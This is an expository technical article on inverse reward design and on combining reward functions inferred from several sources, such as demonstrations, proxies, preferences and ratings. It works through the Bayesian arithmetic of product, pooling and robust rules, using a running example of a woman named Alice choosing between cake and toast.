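# Combining several inferred reward functions in inverse reward design

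## Reward functions as evidence about what people want

A reward function defines an artificial agent's goal by assigning a number to every situation the agent can reach. The agent then chooses actions that it expects to give a high total. Reward functions are hard to write for all but simple tasks, so researchers have built methods that infer them from demonstrations, comparisons between options, instructions in ordinary language, the way people have left a room, and the reward functions that designers write as a first attempt. Each inferred function is evidence about what a person wants, and it can be wrong. Combining inferred reward functions means working out what an agent should believe when two of them conflict.

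*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) illustrates the problem with a woman named Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from language may infer with confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong. Perhaps the language method doesn't account for Alice mentioning toast only to impress her friends, or the choice-based method doesn't account for her giving in to cake in weak moments when she does want to eat better.

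Either story is a case of misspecification, an error in the assumed model of how a source's evidence arises from the true reward. The true reward is the function that expresses what Alice wants, and the agent never observes it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent become more uncertain, using a distribution over possible rewards that is broader than either method's conclusion. They do not try to work out which story is right. The distribution's breadth, and the directions in which it is broad, depend on the link between rewards and the behaviour they produce.

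### Rewards, features and behaviour

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r$, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps the agent plans for. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions.

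Most of the work on combining rewards assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as the number of cakes on the table, and each feature has a weight:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^\top f(s)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of feature values and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Reward functions differ only in their weights, so $\theta$ can stand for the reward function.

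The feature expectations of a policy are the total of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{s \in \tau} f(s)\Big]$$

The expected return of a policy, meaning the total reward it collects on average, is then $\theta^\top \mathcal{F}^{\pi}$. Suppose a household robot serves Alice nine cakes and one toast over ten evenings, so its feature expectations are (9, 1). If her true weights are 1 for cake and 3 for toast, the robot earns 12, while a robot that always served toast would earn 30. If the weights are swapped, the first robot earns 28 and the second earns 10. The notation $\mathcal{F}^{\theta}$ stands for the feature expectations of an agent that optimises $\theta$.

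*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that if two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same expected return under every linear reward, including the true one that nobody has written down. An imitator that matches a demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator wanted. This guarantee depends on the features covering everything the demonstrator cares about. If Alice cares about sugar and no feature measures it, two policies can match on every feature and still differ in what matters to her.

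### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, which is difficult for two reasons. First, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between them are harmless. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number, for example, never changes the best policy. Other differences do change it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Second, people do not act optimally, so an algorithm that looks for a reward under which every observed action was optimal may find only trivial answers, such as a reward of zero everywhere.

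The usual response is to model the person as soft-optimal. A soft-optimal policy chooses better actions more often, with probability exponential in their value. In the form that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big[k\,(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))\big]$$

$$V_t(s) = \frac{1}{k}\ln \sum_a \exp\big[k\,Q_t(s,a)\big]$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

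$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the soft policy afterwards. $V_t(s)$ is a softened maximum over actions, and it also makes the action probabilities add up to one. Soft value iteration computes both by working backwards from the last step. Replacing the softened maximum with an ordinary one gives the textbook algorithm for finding an optimal policy.

The rationality parameter $k$ sets how sharply the policy favours the best action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the policy picks the better one about 73% of the time with $k = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $k = 5$. If they differ by only 0.1, the policy with $k = 1$ picks the better one about 52% of the time. So the model predicts frequent small mistakes and rare large ones. The equations depend on $k$ and the weights only through their product, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish a careful person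 with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Gleave and Toyer leave out $k$ and use the size of the weights to set how sharply the policy favours the best action.

Maximum causal entropy IRL fits a reward to demonstrations under this model. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started from the matching idea: find a policy whose feature expectations equal those of the demonstrations. They observed that this requirement alone does not settle the matter, since usually no truly optimal policy meets it while many randomised policies do. Their tie-breaker is to take the policy with the highest causal entropy,

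$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

which is the most random choice of actions that still matches the data. The idea is to commit to nothing that the demonstrations do not require.

"Causal" means that each action may depend only on states the agent has already seen. This restriction matters when the environment is random. An older version of the method used the entropy of the whole trajectory, which also counts the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer show the problem with an example that has a long path that is certain to reach a goal and a shortcut that may end somewhere bad. In the trajectory formula, a high enough return at the end of the shortcut can make up for the low probability of getting there, so the model favours gambles that no sensible person would take. The two versions are equivalent in deterministic environments.

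Solving this constrained problem produces a reward almost as a by-product. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each feature as a penalty for failing to match it. The policy that comes out is the soft-optimal policy for a reward whose weights are those multipliers. The fitting procedure is then a short loop. Start with some weights $\theta$, compute the soft-optimal policy and its feature expectations, and move the weights in the direction of the gap:

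$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\mathcal{F}^{D} - \mathcal{F}^{\theta}\big)$$

$\mathcal{F}^{D}$ is the average feature total in the demonstrations $D$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the demonstrations contain more cake than the current policy produces, the weight on cake goes up. For linear rewards these are the same steps that would maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the matching view and the statistical view agree. The loop comes to rest when the gap is zero, and this gives the method its key property: **the fitted reward, under soft-optimal planning, reproduces the feature expectations of the demonstrations.**

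Suppose Alice repeatedly chooses between cake and toast, and takes cake nine times in ten. Fitting a soft-optimal model to her choices makes the weight on cake exceed the weight on toast by $\ln 9 / k$, or about 2.2 when $k = 1$. Only the difference matters, so weights of 2.2 and 0 fit as well as weights of 12.2 and 10. A soft-optimal agent with the fitted weights and the same $k$ also takes cake nine times in ten, whereas an agent that optimised those weights exactly would take it every time. The fit doesn't show whether Alice wanted cake on the occasions she took it.

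Ziebart and colleagues compared the maximum causal entropy model with maximum margin planning on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect hovering flights of 100 time steps each by adding noise to a good controller's actions, then used each method to recover a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function has an optimal trajectory that matches the features of such shaky flights. The maximum causal entropy model matched the demonstrated performance on average, and the optimal controller for its learned cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost function. The test favored this model in one respect, because random noise in the controls is closer to the sort of error that the soft-optimal model allows for than a systematic error, such as a standing weakness for cake.

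Gleave and Toyer called the approach the most popular formulation of IRL in 2022, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still builds on it, for models of very large populations of agents. However, it returns a single reward, while Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations. A distribution is closer to what an agent needs when it is unsure what Alice wants, but as of 2022 researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in small environments.

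### From a proxy reward to the true one

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot still needs to infer what its designer wants after she has written down a reward function. In their example, the designer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly, keep to dirt paths and stay off the grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. On their account, the function is a proxy reward, and the robot should treat it as an observation about the true reward, made in a particular setting.

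Inverse reward design (IRD) turns this into a probabilistic model of how designers work.

1. The designer has a true reward $\theta^*$ in mind, which she cannot write out exactly, and a training environment in which she can try things.
2. She tries a proxy $\tilde\theta$. The agent plans with it in the training environment, and its behaviour there has feature expectations $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$.
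3. She judges the behaviour by what she really wants. Its worth to her is the true return, $\theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$.
4. She is more likely to settle on a proxy the better the behaviour it produces, and the model makes this probability exponential in the true return: $p(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}\big)$.
5. The agent sees only $\tilde\theta$ and applies Bayes' rule to reason backwards: $p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta) \propto p(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)$, where $p(\theta^*)$ is the prior, the agent's belief before it saw the proxy.

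The number $\beta$ plays the same role for the designer as $k$ does for the agent. At $\beta = 0$ she picks proxies at random, so the agent learns nothing from her choice. A large $\beta$ means she almost always picks a proxy that works well in training.

The lava example follows from step 4. The training environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero for every behaviour there. A true reward that punishes lava severely therefore explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the proxy doesn't change the agent's belief about lava. The agent does learn something about grass, because the designer watched the robot cross or avoid it.

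IRD depends on the assumption that the designer's choice of proxy depends on the environment in which they tested it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as an unknown random quantity, but assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. An agent in that model could draw no special conclusion from the absence of lava in training. IRD is otherwise quite permissive. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not belong to the set of proxies the designer chose from, and that the agent needs only a prior over true rewards and a workable way to update it. IRD also extends to designers who write a separate proxy for each of several environments, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018).

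The hard part is a factor that the proportionality sign in step 4 hides. For the probabilities of all possible proxies to add up to one, the exponential needs a divisor:

$$\tilde{Z}(\theta) = \int \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta'}\big)\,d\tilde\theta'$$

Such a constant cancels in many uses of Bayes' rule, but this one depends on $\theta$, the candidate for the true reward, so it differs between the candidates the agent is comparing. Without it, a candidate that gave a high score to every behaviour would rank above one that singled out the behaviour the designer chose. Dividing by the constant corrects for this by accounting for how good the behaviour from all the other proxies would have been. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people understand language. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant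 all would have used the stronger sentence.

The integral is hard to compute. Evaluating the integrand for a single proxy requires solving a planning problem to determine what an agent with that proxy would do. There are infinitely many proxies, and the value of the integral changes with each candidate $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways to get around this. In one, they sampled a finite set of weight vectors, planned for each, and replaced the integral with a sum. They found that including the candidate itself in the sum helped.

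The other approximation matters more for what follows. It replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories, raised to the power $\beta$, so that the agent's belief becomes

$$\hat{p}(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \left(\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}\big)}{\int \exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)\,d\tau}\right)^{\beta} p(\theta)$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the feature total of a trajectory. The fraction is the likelihood that maximum entropy IRL (the trajectory version) gives to a demonstration with feature totals $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$. Raising it to the power $\beta$ amounts to having seen $\beta$ such demonstrations. So the agent plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the feature expectations of the resulting behaviour, and runs IRL as if the designer had personally demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. The more it trusts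 her skill at reward design, the more imaginary demonstrations it counts.

In this procedure, the proxy's weights affect the agent's belief only through the behaviour they produce in training, so two proxies with quite different weights but the same training behaviour lead to the same belief. This loses information if the weights themselves were meaningful, but it makes the inference more robust if the designer only ever checked the behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues later apply the same conversion, from a reward to behaviour and back to a reward, to two rewards at once in Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD).

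### Does it keep the robot out of the lava?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain (target, dirt, grass and lava). The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot's path touched a lava cell, and compared IRD with a baseline robot that planned with the proxy as written.

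In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain. The first simply introduced lava at test time, as in the designer's story. The second gave the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava. One sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, so a robot relying on the wrong sensor would go straight to the lava. In the remaining two conditions, the robot had only noisy 50-dimensional readings from each terrain type. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted a linear reward directly to the raw readings or trained a classifier for the three known terrains and put her weights on its output.

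With terrain indicators, the robots that used IRD avoided the lava in the first condition and strayed onto the deceptive cells less than the literal robot in the second. The results were essentially the same with raw readings, which is more impressive because neither the designer nor the robot had a variable for lava.

Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had to assign each lava cell to one of the three terrains it knew, so on a map with several lava cells there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target. IRD also suffered because its inference planned over the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear transformation of the readings. It had to find linear weights that reproduced the training behaviour and, at the same time, work out the right uncertainty about them. Real designers often build rewards on learned classifiers, so this is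 perhaps the most important condition.

IRD was only partly responsible for the good results, because the robots also planned in a risk-averse way. They sampled reward functions from the inferred distribution and chose a path that did well under the worst of them, with the worst case taken separately at each step. Risk-averse planning was essential because an agent that maximises expected reward, and has no prospect of learning more, behaves as if the average of the distribution were the true reward, so its uncertainty about lava makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method in a preliminary comparison on the two indicator conditions, so the results for those conditions may somewhat overstate how well it works. A robot that avoids whatever it has never seen would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

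No human designers took part, and the model of their errors was simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic biases in designers, non-linear rewards and the cost of repeated planning as topics for later work. They also note that, as with any Bayesian method, the inference cannot do well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

### Two rewards and one belief

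In Lavaland, the agent has one proxy reward and is uncertain only about the parts of it that training never tested. Alice's assistant has a harder problem because it has two rewards that disagree about the choice it has to make. One may come from IRL and the other from a designer, or both may come from people who wrote down what they thought was wanted.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues state the problem in general form. The agent has two input rewards, $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$, each designed or inferred from one source. It will act to obtain reward, but unlike the Lavaland robot it can also gather more information about the reward as it goes, so the spread of its belief matters as well as the average. What distribution

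$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2)$$

over the true reward should it hold? For Alice, the question is how much probability belongs on toast, how much on cake, and whether to leave room for an Alice who likes both equally or would rather have neither.

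## Multiplying the evidence, and what happens when one source is misread

The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence about the same unknown is to multiply their likelihoods. For Alice's assistant, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) \propto p(\theta^*)\,p(\tilde\theta^1 \mid \theta^*)\,p(\tilde\theta^2 \mid \theta^*)$$

where the likelihood $p(\tilde\theta^i \mid \theta^*)$ is the probability that source $i$ would have produced the reward it did if $\theta^*$ were the true one. The rule assumes that the sources are independent given the true reward, which means that a mistake in one carries no information about mistakes in the other. If the language method and the choice-based method had both learned from the same ten evenings, multiplying would count those evenings twice.

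Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that Alice prefers toast or that she prefers cake, and starts out undecided. If her words are four times as probable under a preference for toast, and her choices last week are three times as probable, multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 1 for toast. If her choices had favoured cake by 3 to 1 instead, the odds would be 4 to 3 for toast. So the assistant grows surer when the sources agree and less sure when they conflict, as it should. Multiplying goes wrong once the assistant also considers rewards that lie between the two, but it has worked well where the sources complement each other.

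### One proxy for each environment

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan applied the rule to proxy rewards. A designer who tunes one reward for many environments often goes round in circles, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. In their method, which they call independent reward design, the designer writes a separate proxy $\tilde\theta_i$ for each training environment $M_i$, and the robot multiplies the inverse reward design (IRD) likelihoods:

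$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto p(\theta^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta^*, M_i)$$

The proxies can have very different weights without conflicting. A room with no vase does not determine the weight on vases, but a second room with a vase can. Lavaland's training maps left the weight on lava undetermined in the same way. Averaging the two sets of weights would include the arbitrary weight the designer gave vases in the first room.

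Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online. Participants moved sliders that set the reward weights, watched the path the robot then took, and tried to match a target path that came from a hidden true reward. Thirty people did this in five grid worlds, and sixty did it with a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to move near a table, a vase and a person. Each participant designed a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the true return the robot loses by not planning with the true reward. Participants also rated designing separate rewards as much easier.

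Part of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from designing the rewards separately. To check, the researchers also ran IRD on the single joint reward, as if the designer had chosen the same proxy in every environment. This improved the results of joint design in the grid worlds, but separate design still produced significantly less regret in both studies.

Three follow-up studies in grid worlds, each with 80 participants, looked for the limits of the advantage. On average it shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret, and in some conditions it disappeared:

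- When each environment contained only two of the five terrain types, or all five, the two approaches did about equally well. With two types the trade-off is trivial either way, and with five the designer has to get every weight right in every environment, just as in joint design.
- When few weight vectors produced the target path in each environment, the improvement in regret was smaller and no longer statistically significant.
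- The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret stayed lower throughout.

These conditions favour multiplying. One person wrote all the proxies with the same true reward in mind, and checked each proxy against a path that the reward had generated. The IRD model of the designer was therefore roughly correct, and the proxies differed mainly in which trade-offs each environment had tested. Unlike in Alice's case, the evidence itself did not conflict.

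### Treating any behaviour as a choice

To multiply evidence of different kinds, the agent needs a likelihood for each kind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe. They treat whatever a person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but can't score a sentence or the press of a button. The person chooses approximately rationally:

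$$p(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(k\, r_\theta(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(k\, r_\theta(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the total reward of a trajectory under weights $\theta$, and $k$ is the person's rationality parameter. When someone compares two trajectories, the options are those two trajectories. When someone switches the robot off, the options are switching it off and leaving it alone. Switching it off grounds to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, so the robot learns that standing still was probably better than the rest of its plan. For an instruction such as "avoid the rug", the options are all the instructions the person might have given, and each grounds to the trajectories that obey it. For a proxy reward, the options are the proxies the designer could have written, and each grounds to the behaviour it produces in training.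 In this case the recipe reduces to IRD.

If the choices are independent given the reward, the likelihood of $n$ of them is again a product:

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(k_i\, r_\theta(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\big(k_i\, r_\theta(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

Each kind of feedback has its own $k_i$, which sets how much weight the agent gives it. The order of the evidence does not affect the final belief, so an agent can use all of one kind before starting on another. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations to form an initial belief and then refined it by asking people to compare options.

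The method can go wrong if the agent misjudges which options the person had, which it often has to guess. If Alice takes cake in a café that has run out of toast, her choice doesn't show whether she prefers cake to toast, but an agent that assumes toast was available will count it as evidence that she does. The product also leaves out the person's decision to give one kind of feedback rather than another. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, and they propose a further likelihood for that "meta-choice".

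### One shared posterior or an average of separate rewards

Computing this product exactly is practical only in small problems. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, approximate it with neural networks, using four kinds of feedback. Each has its own likelihood:

- For a preference between two trajectories, the probability of preferring the first is $\exp(kR_1)/(\exp(kR_1)+\exp(kR_2))$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their returns. This is the Bradley–Terry model.
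- For a demonstration, the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(kQ^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally.
- For a rating, the model supposes that the person has a noisy impression of the return $R$ and reports a score of $j$ when the impression falls between two cutpoints, $b_{j-1}$ and $b_j$. The probability of that score is $F(b_j - R) - F(b_{j-1} - R)$, where $F$ is the logistic function. The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, since people may use a scale unevenly.
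- For a stop, the probability that the person intervenes at a given step rises with the value the agent has lost through poor actions so far, with older losses counting for less.

A single network takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward there. This is the shared posterior, and all four kinds of feedback train it together. A second network estimates $Q^*$, which the demonstration and stop likelihoods need. The training objective is, in outline,

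$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log p_m(D_m \mid R)\big] \;-\; \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TD}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}}$$

The first term sums the log-likelihoods of the data $D_m$ over each kind of feedback $m$, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. The second keeps the posterior $q$ close to the prior $p$, and the third keeps the two networks consistent with each other.

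Baur and colleagues' objective has no weights for the different kinds of feedback, which they present as an advantage because nobody has to decide how much each kind should count. But the likelihoods contain rationality parameters, rating cutpoints and a sensitivity for stops, which have much the same effect as weights. These can in principle be inferred along with the reward, but someone still has to choose a model of the annotator first.

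The tests used simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three control tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a policy trained on the true reward. Combining all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best score in four of the six environments. In the control task LunarLander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, higher than the full combination. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference policy is only approximately optimal.

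Using four kinds of feedback also meant having more feedback in total, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the total held fixed. In the control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind. In the grid worlds, using only one informative kind often worked better than splitting the total four ways, so at least some of the original gain there probably came from having more data.

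The main alternative is to train a reward function on each kind of feedback separately and average their outputs. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and preferences between such descriptions. They generated 10,000 examples of each from expert agents, trained one reward model per kind, and rewarded a new agent with the average of the six models' outputs. A second version gave less weight to the more uncertain models. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in the running task HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Early experiments suggested that well-chosen subsets would beat all six together.

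Averaging reward functions is sensitive to their scale. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but makes it count ten times as much in the average. Metz and colleagues also found that the correlation between a learned reward and the true one was a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on the learned reward would behave. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward. Two reward models can therefore both lead to good behaviour while assigning quite different values to the same situations, and averaging those values may not lead to good behaviour.

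Baur and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the averaging study, compared averaging directly with the shared posterior. Averaging scored 94.1, 54.9 and 47.3 in the three grid worlds and 59.9 in LunarLander. The shared posterior scored 100 in the first two grid worlds and beat averaging in all four environments, although the gap in the first was small. It also matched or beat a slower sampling method in the grid worlds, using about a thirtieth of the computing time. So if the likelihoods are about right, multiplying them seems clearly better than averaging separately trained rewards.

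### Sure of something neither source believes

Now consider Alice again, with a single weight that is positive if she prefers toast and negative if she prefers cake. The language method's belief about the weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred at 4, and the choice-based method's is a Gaussian centred at −4. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The product of two Gaussians, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, is another Gaussian with

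$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

Here the merged belief is centred at 0, and its standard deviation is about 0.35 because $1/\sigma^2 = 4 + 4 = 8$. The agent is now sure that the weight is near 0, although 0 is 8 of each source's own standard deviations from the centre of that source's belief. Under either source alone, the probability that the weight was at 0 or beyond was less than one in a quadrillion.

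A soft-optimal Alice with $k = 1$ would choose toast 98% of the time if the weight were 4 and 2% of the time if it were −4. The merged belief puts 95% of its probability on weights at which she would choose toast between 33% and 67% of the time. She may be that indifferent, but the agent has no good reason to be so confident that she is.

The formula for $\sigma$ doesn't contain the distance between the centres, so the agent becomes exactly as confident when the sources contradict each other as when they agree perfectly. The conflict shows up only in the normalising constant. With a flat prior, the area under the product of the two curves is about 0.56 when the centres coincide and about $9 \times 10^{-29}$ when they are at −4 and 4. Normalisation scales both up to 1 and discards that information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that, in general, when misspecification makes two rewards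 conflict, every candidate has a very low likelihood under at least one of them, so the posterior is low everywhere and normalising it probably gives "garbage". One of the merging methods they test uses this same Gaussian arithmetic.

This can happen without a bell curve. Suppose the three candidates are preferring toast, preferring cake and liking both equally. One source gives toast a relative likelihood of 1 and cake 0.0001, the other gives the reverse, and both give 0.02 to liking both equally. The products are 0.0001 for toast, 0.0001 for cake and 0.0004 for liking both equally. Liking both equally therefore gets two thirds of the probability, even though it fits both sources poorly.

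### Ways to keep the disagreement

Multiplying is appropriate if both sources are right apart from independent errors of the assumed size. If the agent thinks instead that one of them is right and doesn't know which, it can take a weighted mixture of the two beliefs:

$$p(\theta) = w\,p_1(\theta) + (1-w)\,p_2(\theta)$$

This is called linear pooling. With equal weights, the result has one peak at −4, another at 4 and almost nothing in between. The average is still 0, but the standard deviation is about 4, so the agent recognizes its uncertainty. However, a mixture doesn't accumulate evidence, so two independent sources that both point to 4 leave the agent no surer than either would alone. In the robot-arm study, pooling the separate rewards this way would have lost most of their information, because each was informative about a different trade-off.

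Logarithmic pooling multiplies the beliefs after raising each to a power:

$$p(\theta) \propto p_1(\theta)^{w}\,p_2(\theta)^{1-w}$$

With equal weights, this avoids counting shared evidence twice, but it doesn't fix Alice's problem. The merged belief still has a single peak at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Lowering both exponents to 1/32 would raise the standard deviation to 2, putting −4 and 4 within two standard deviations of the centre. But it would widen the merged belief just as much if the two sources agreed.

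Changing the likelihoods is more promising. A Gaussian's tails fall away so fast that large errors have almost no probability. A heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy has a similar peak but allows for an occasional error of almost any size. If the two sources have Cauchy likelihoods centred at −4 and 4 with a scale of 0.5, their product has peaks very close to those two values and is about one sixteenth as high at 0 as at the peaks. The product therefore preserves a large disagreement between the sources, but it averages out a small one, because the two peaks merge into one when the centres are no more than 1 apart.

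The agent can also represent the possibility that a source has been misread. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being worthless, in which case its report could be anything between −10 and 10, and suppose the prior is flat over the same range. If the reports are −4 and 4, it's almost impossible that both sources are sound. The agent then puts 47% of its probability near −4, 47% near 4, and 5% across the whole range in case both are worthless. If both reports are 4, it puts 98% of its probability on the sharp belief that plain multiplication would give.

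| Rule | Sources at −4 and 4 | Both sources at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One peak at 0, standard deviation 0.35 | One peak at 4, standard deviation 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | One peak at 0, standard deviation 0.5 | One peak at 4, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | Equal peaks at −4 and 4 | One peak at 4, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Product, each source worthless 10% of the time | 47% near −4, 47% near 4, 5% spread out | 98% on the same peak as the product |

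The last rule looks best in this example, but to use it we have to specify how often sources fail and what evidence they give when they do. It also treats each source as either completely sound or worthless, even though a source may be right about most of a reward function's weights and wrong about one.

### How far a wrong model of people can mislead

All of this would matter less if conflicts as severe as Alice's were rare. Whether they are rare depends on how badly an imperfect model of people can distort an inferred reward.

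In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of using the wrong value for the rationality parameter, $k$. Much earlier work used one value for every kind of feedback, or left the parameter out, which amounts to setting it to 1, even though steering a robot by hand may be far harder than picking the better of two paths. In simulated grid worlds, they compared three agents: one that used $k = 1$, one that estimated $k$ from feedback on known rewards, and one that was given the true value. When people made many mistakes, the agent that estimated $k$ did much better than the one that used $k = 1$, and about as well as the one given the true value.

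Overestimating $k$ did more damage than underestimating it, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a person makes a choice whose true reward is $d$ lower than that of the best option. If the agent assumes rationality $\hat{k}$, then the likelihood of the true reward $\theta^*$ given that choice is at most

$$\exp(-\hat{k}\,d)$$

For a mistake that lowers the reward by 2, the limit is 0.135 if the agent assumes $\hat{k} = 1$ and 0.000045 if it assumes $\hat{k} = 5$. The product rule multiplies everything the other sources have contributed by that factor, so a single overtrusted source can nearly rule out the true reward. Underestimating $k$ mostly leaves the agent less certain than it could be. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates whatever $\hat{k}$ the agent assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low $\hat{k}$ when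 there is no good estimate of $k$.

Baur and colleagues ran a related test on their shared posterior by making one kind of feedback much less reliable than the model assumed. When they corrupted preferences, ratings or stops, the combination kept at least 90% of its original score in the two grid worlds they discuss, while models trained on the corrupted feedback alone kept as little as 10%. This is good evidence that reliable sources can make up for an unreliable one. But corrupting only the demonstrations cut the combined score to between 38% and 50% of its original value, about as bad as corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once. Each grid world had only one demonstration, compared with 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stops. One likely reason for its influence is that a demonstration adds a factor to the product for every action in it, and the model assumed a rationality of 10 when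 the real value was 0.1.

These corruptions were mostly noise. Near-random preferences don't shift the belief in any particular direction, so the other sources can outweigh them fairly easily. Alice's weakness for cake is harder to outweigh because it shifts the belief in the same direction every evening.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated systematic errors, including short-sightedness, a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, and optimism about the chance of good outcomes. Estimating $k$ helped with the first two but made no difference for optimism. In many cases, the agent that estimated $k$ still did much worse than one that knew the exact form of the bias, because $k$ sets only the amount of random error and cannot represent a systematic bias.

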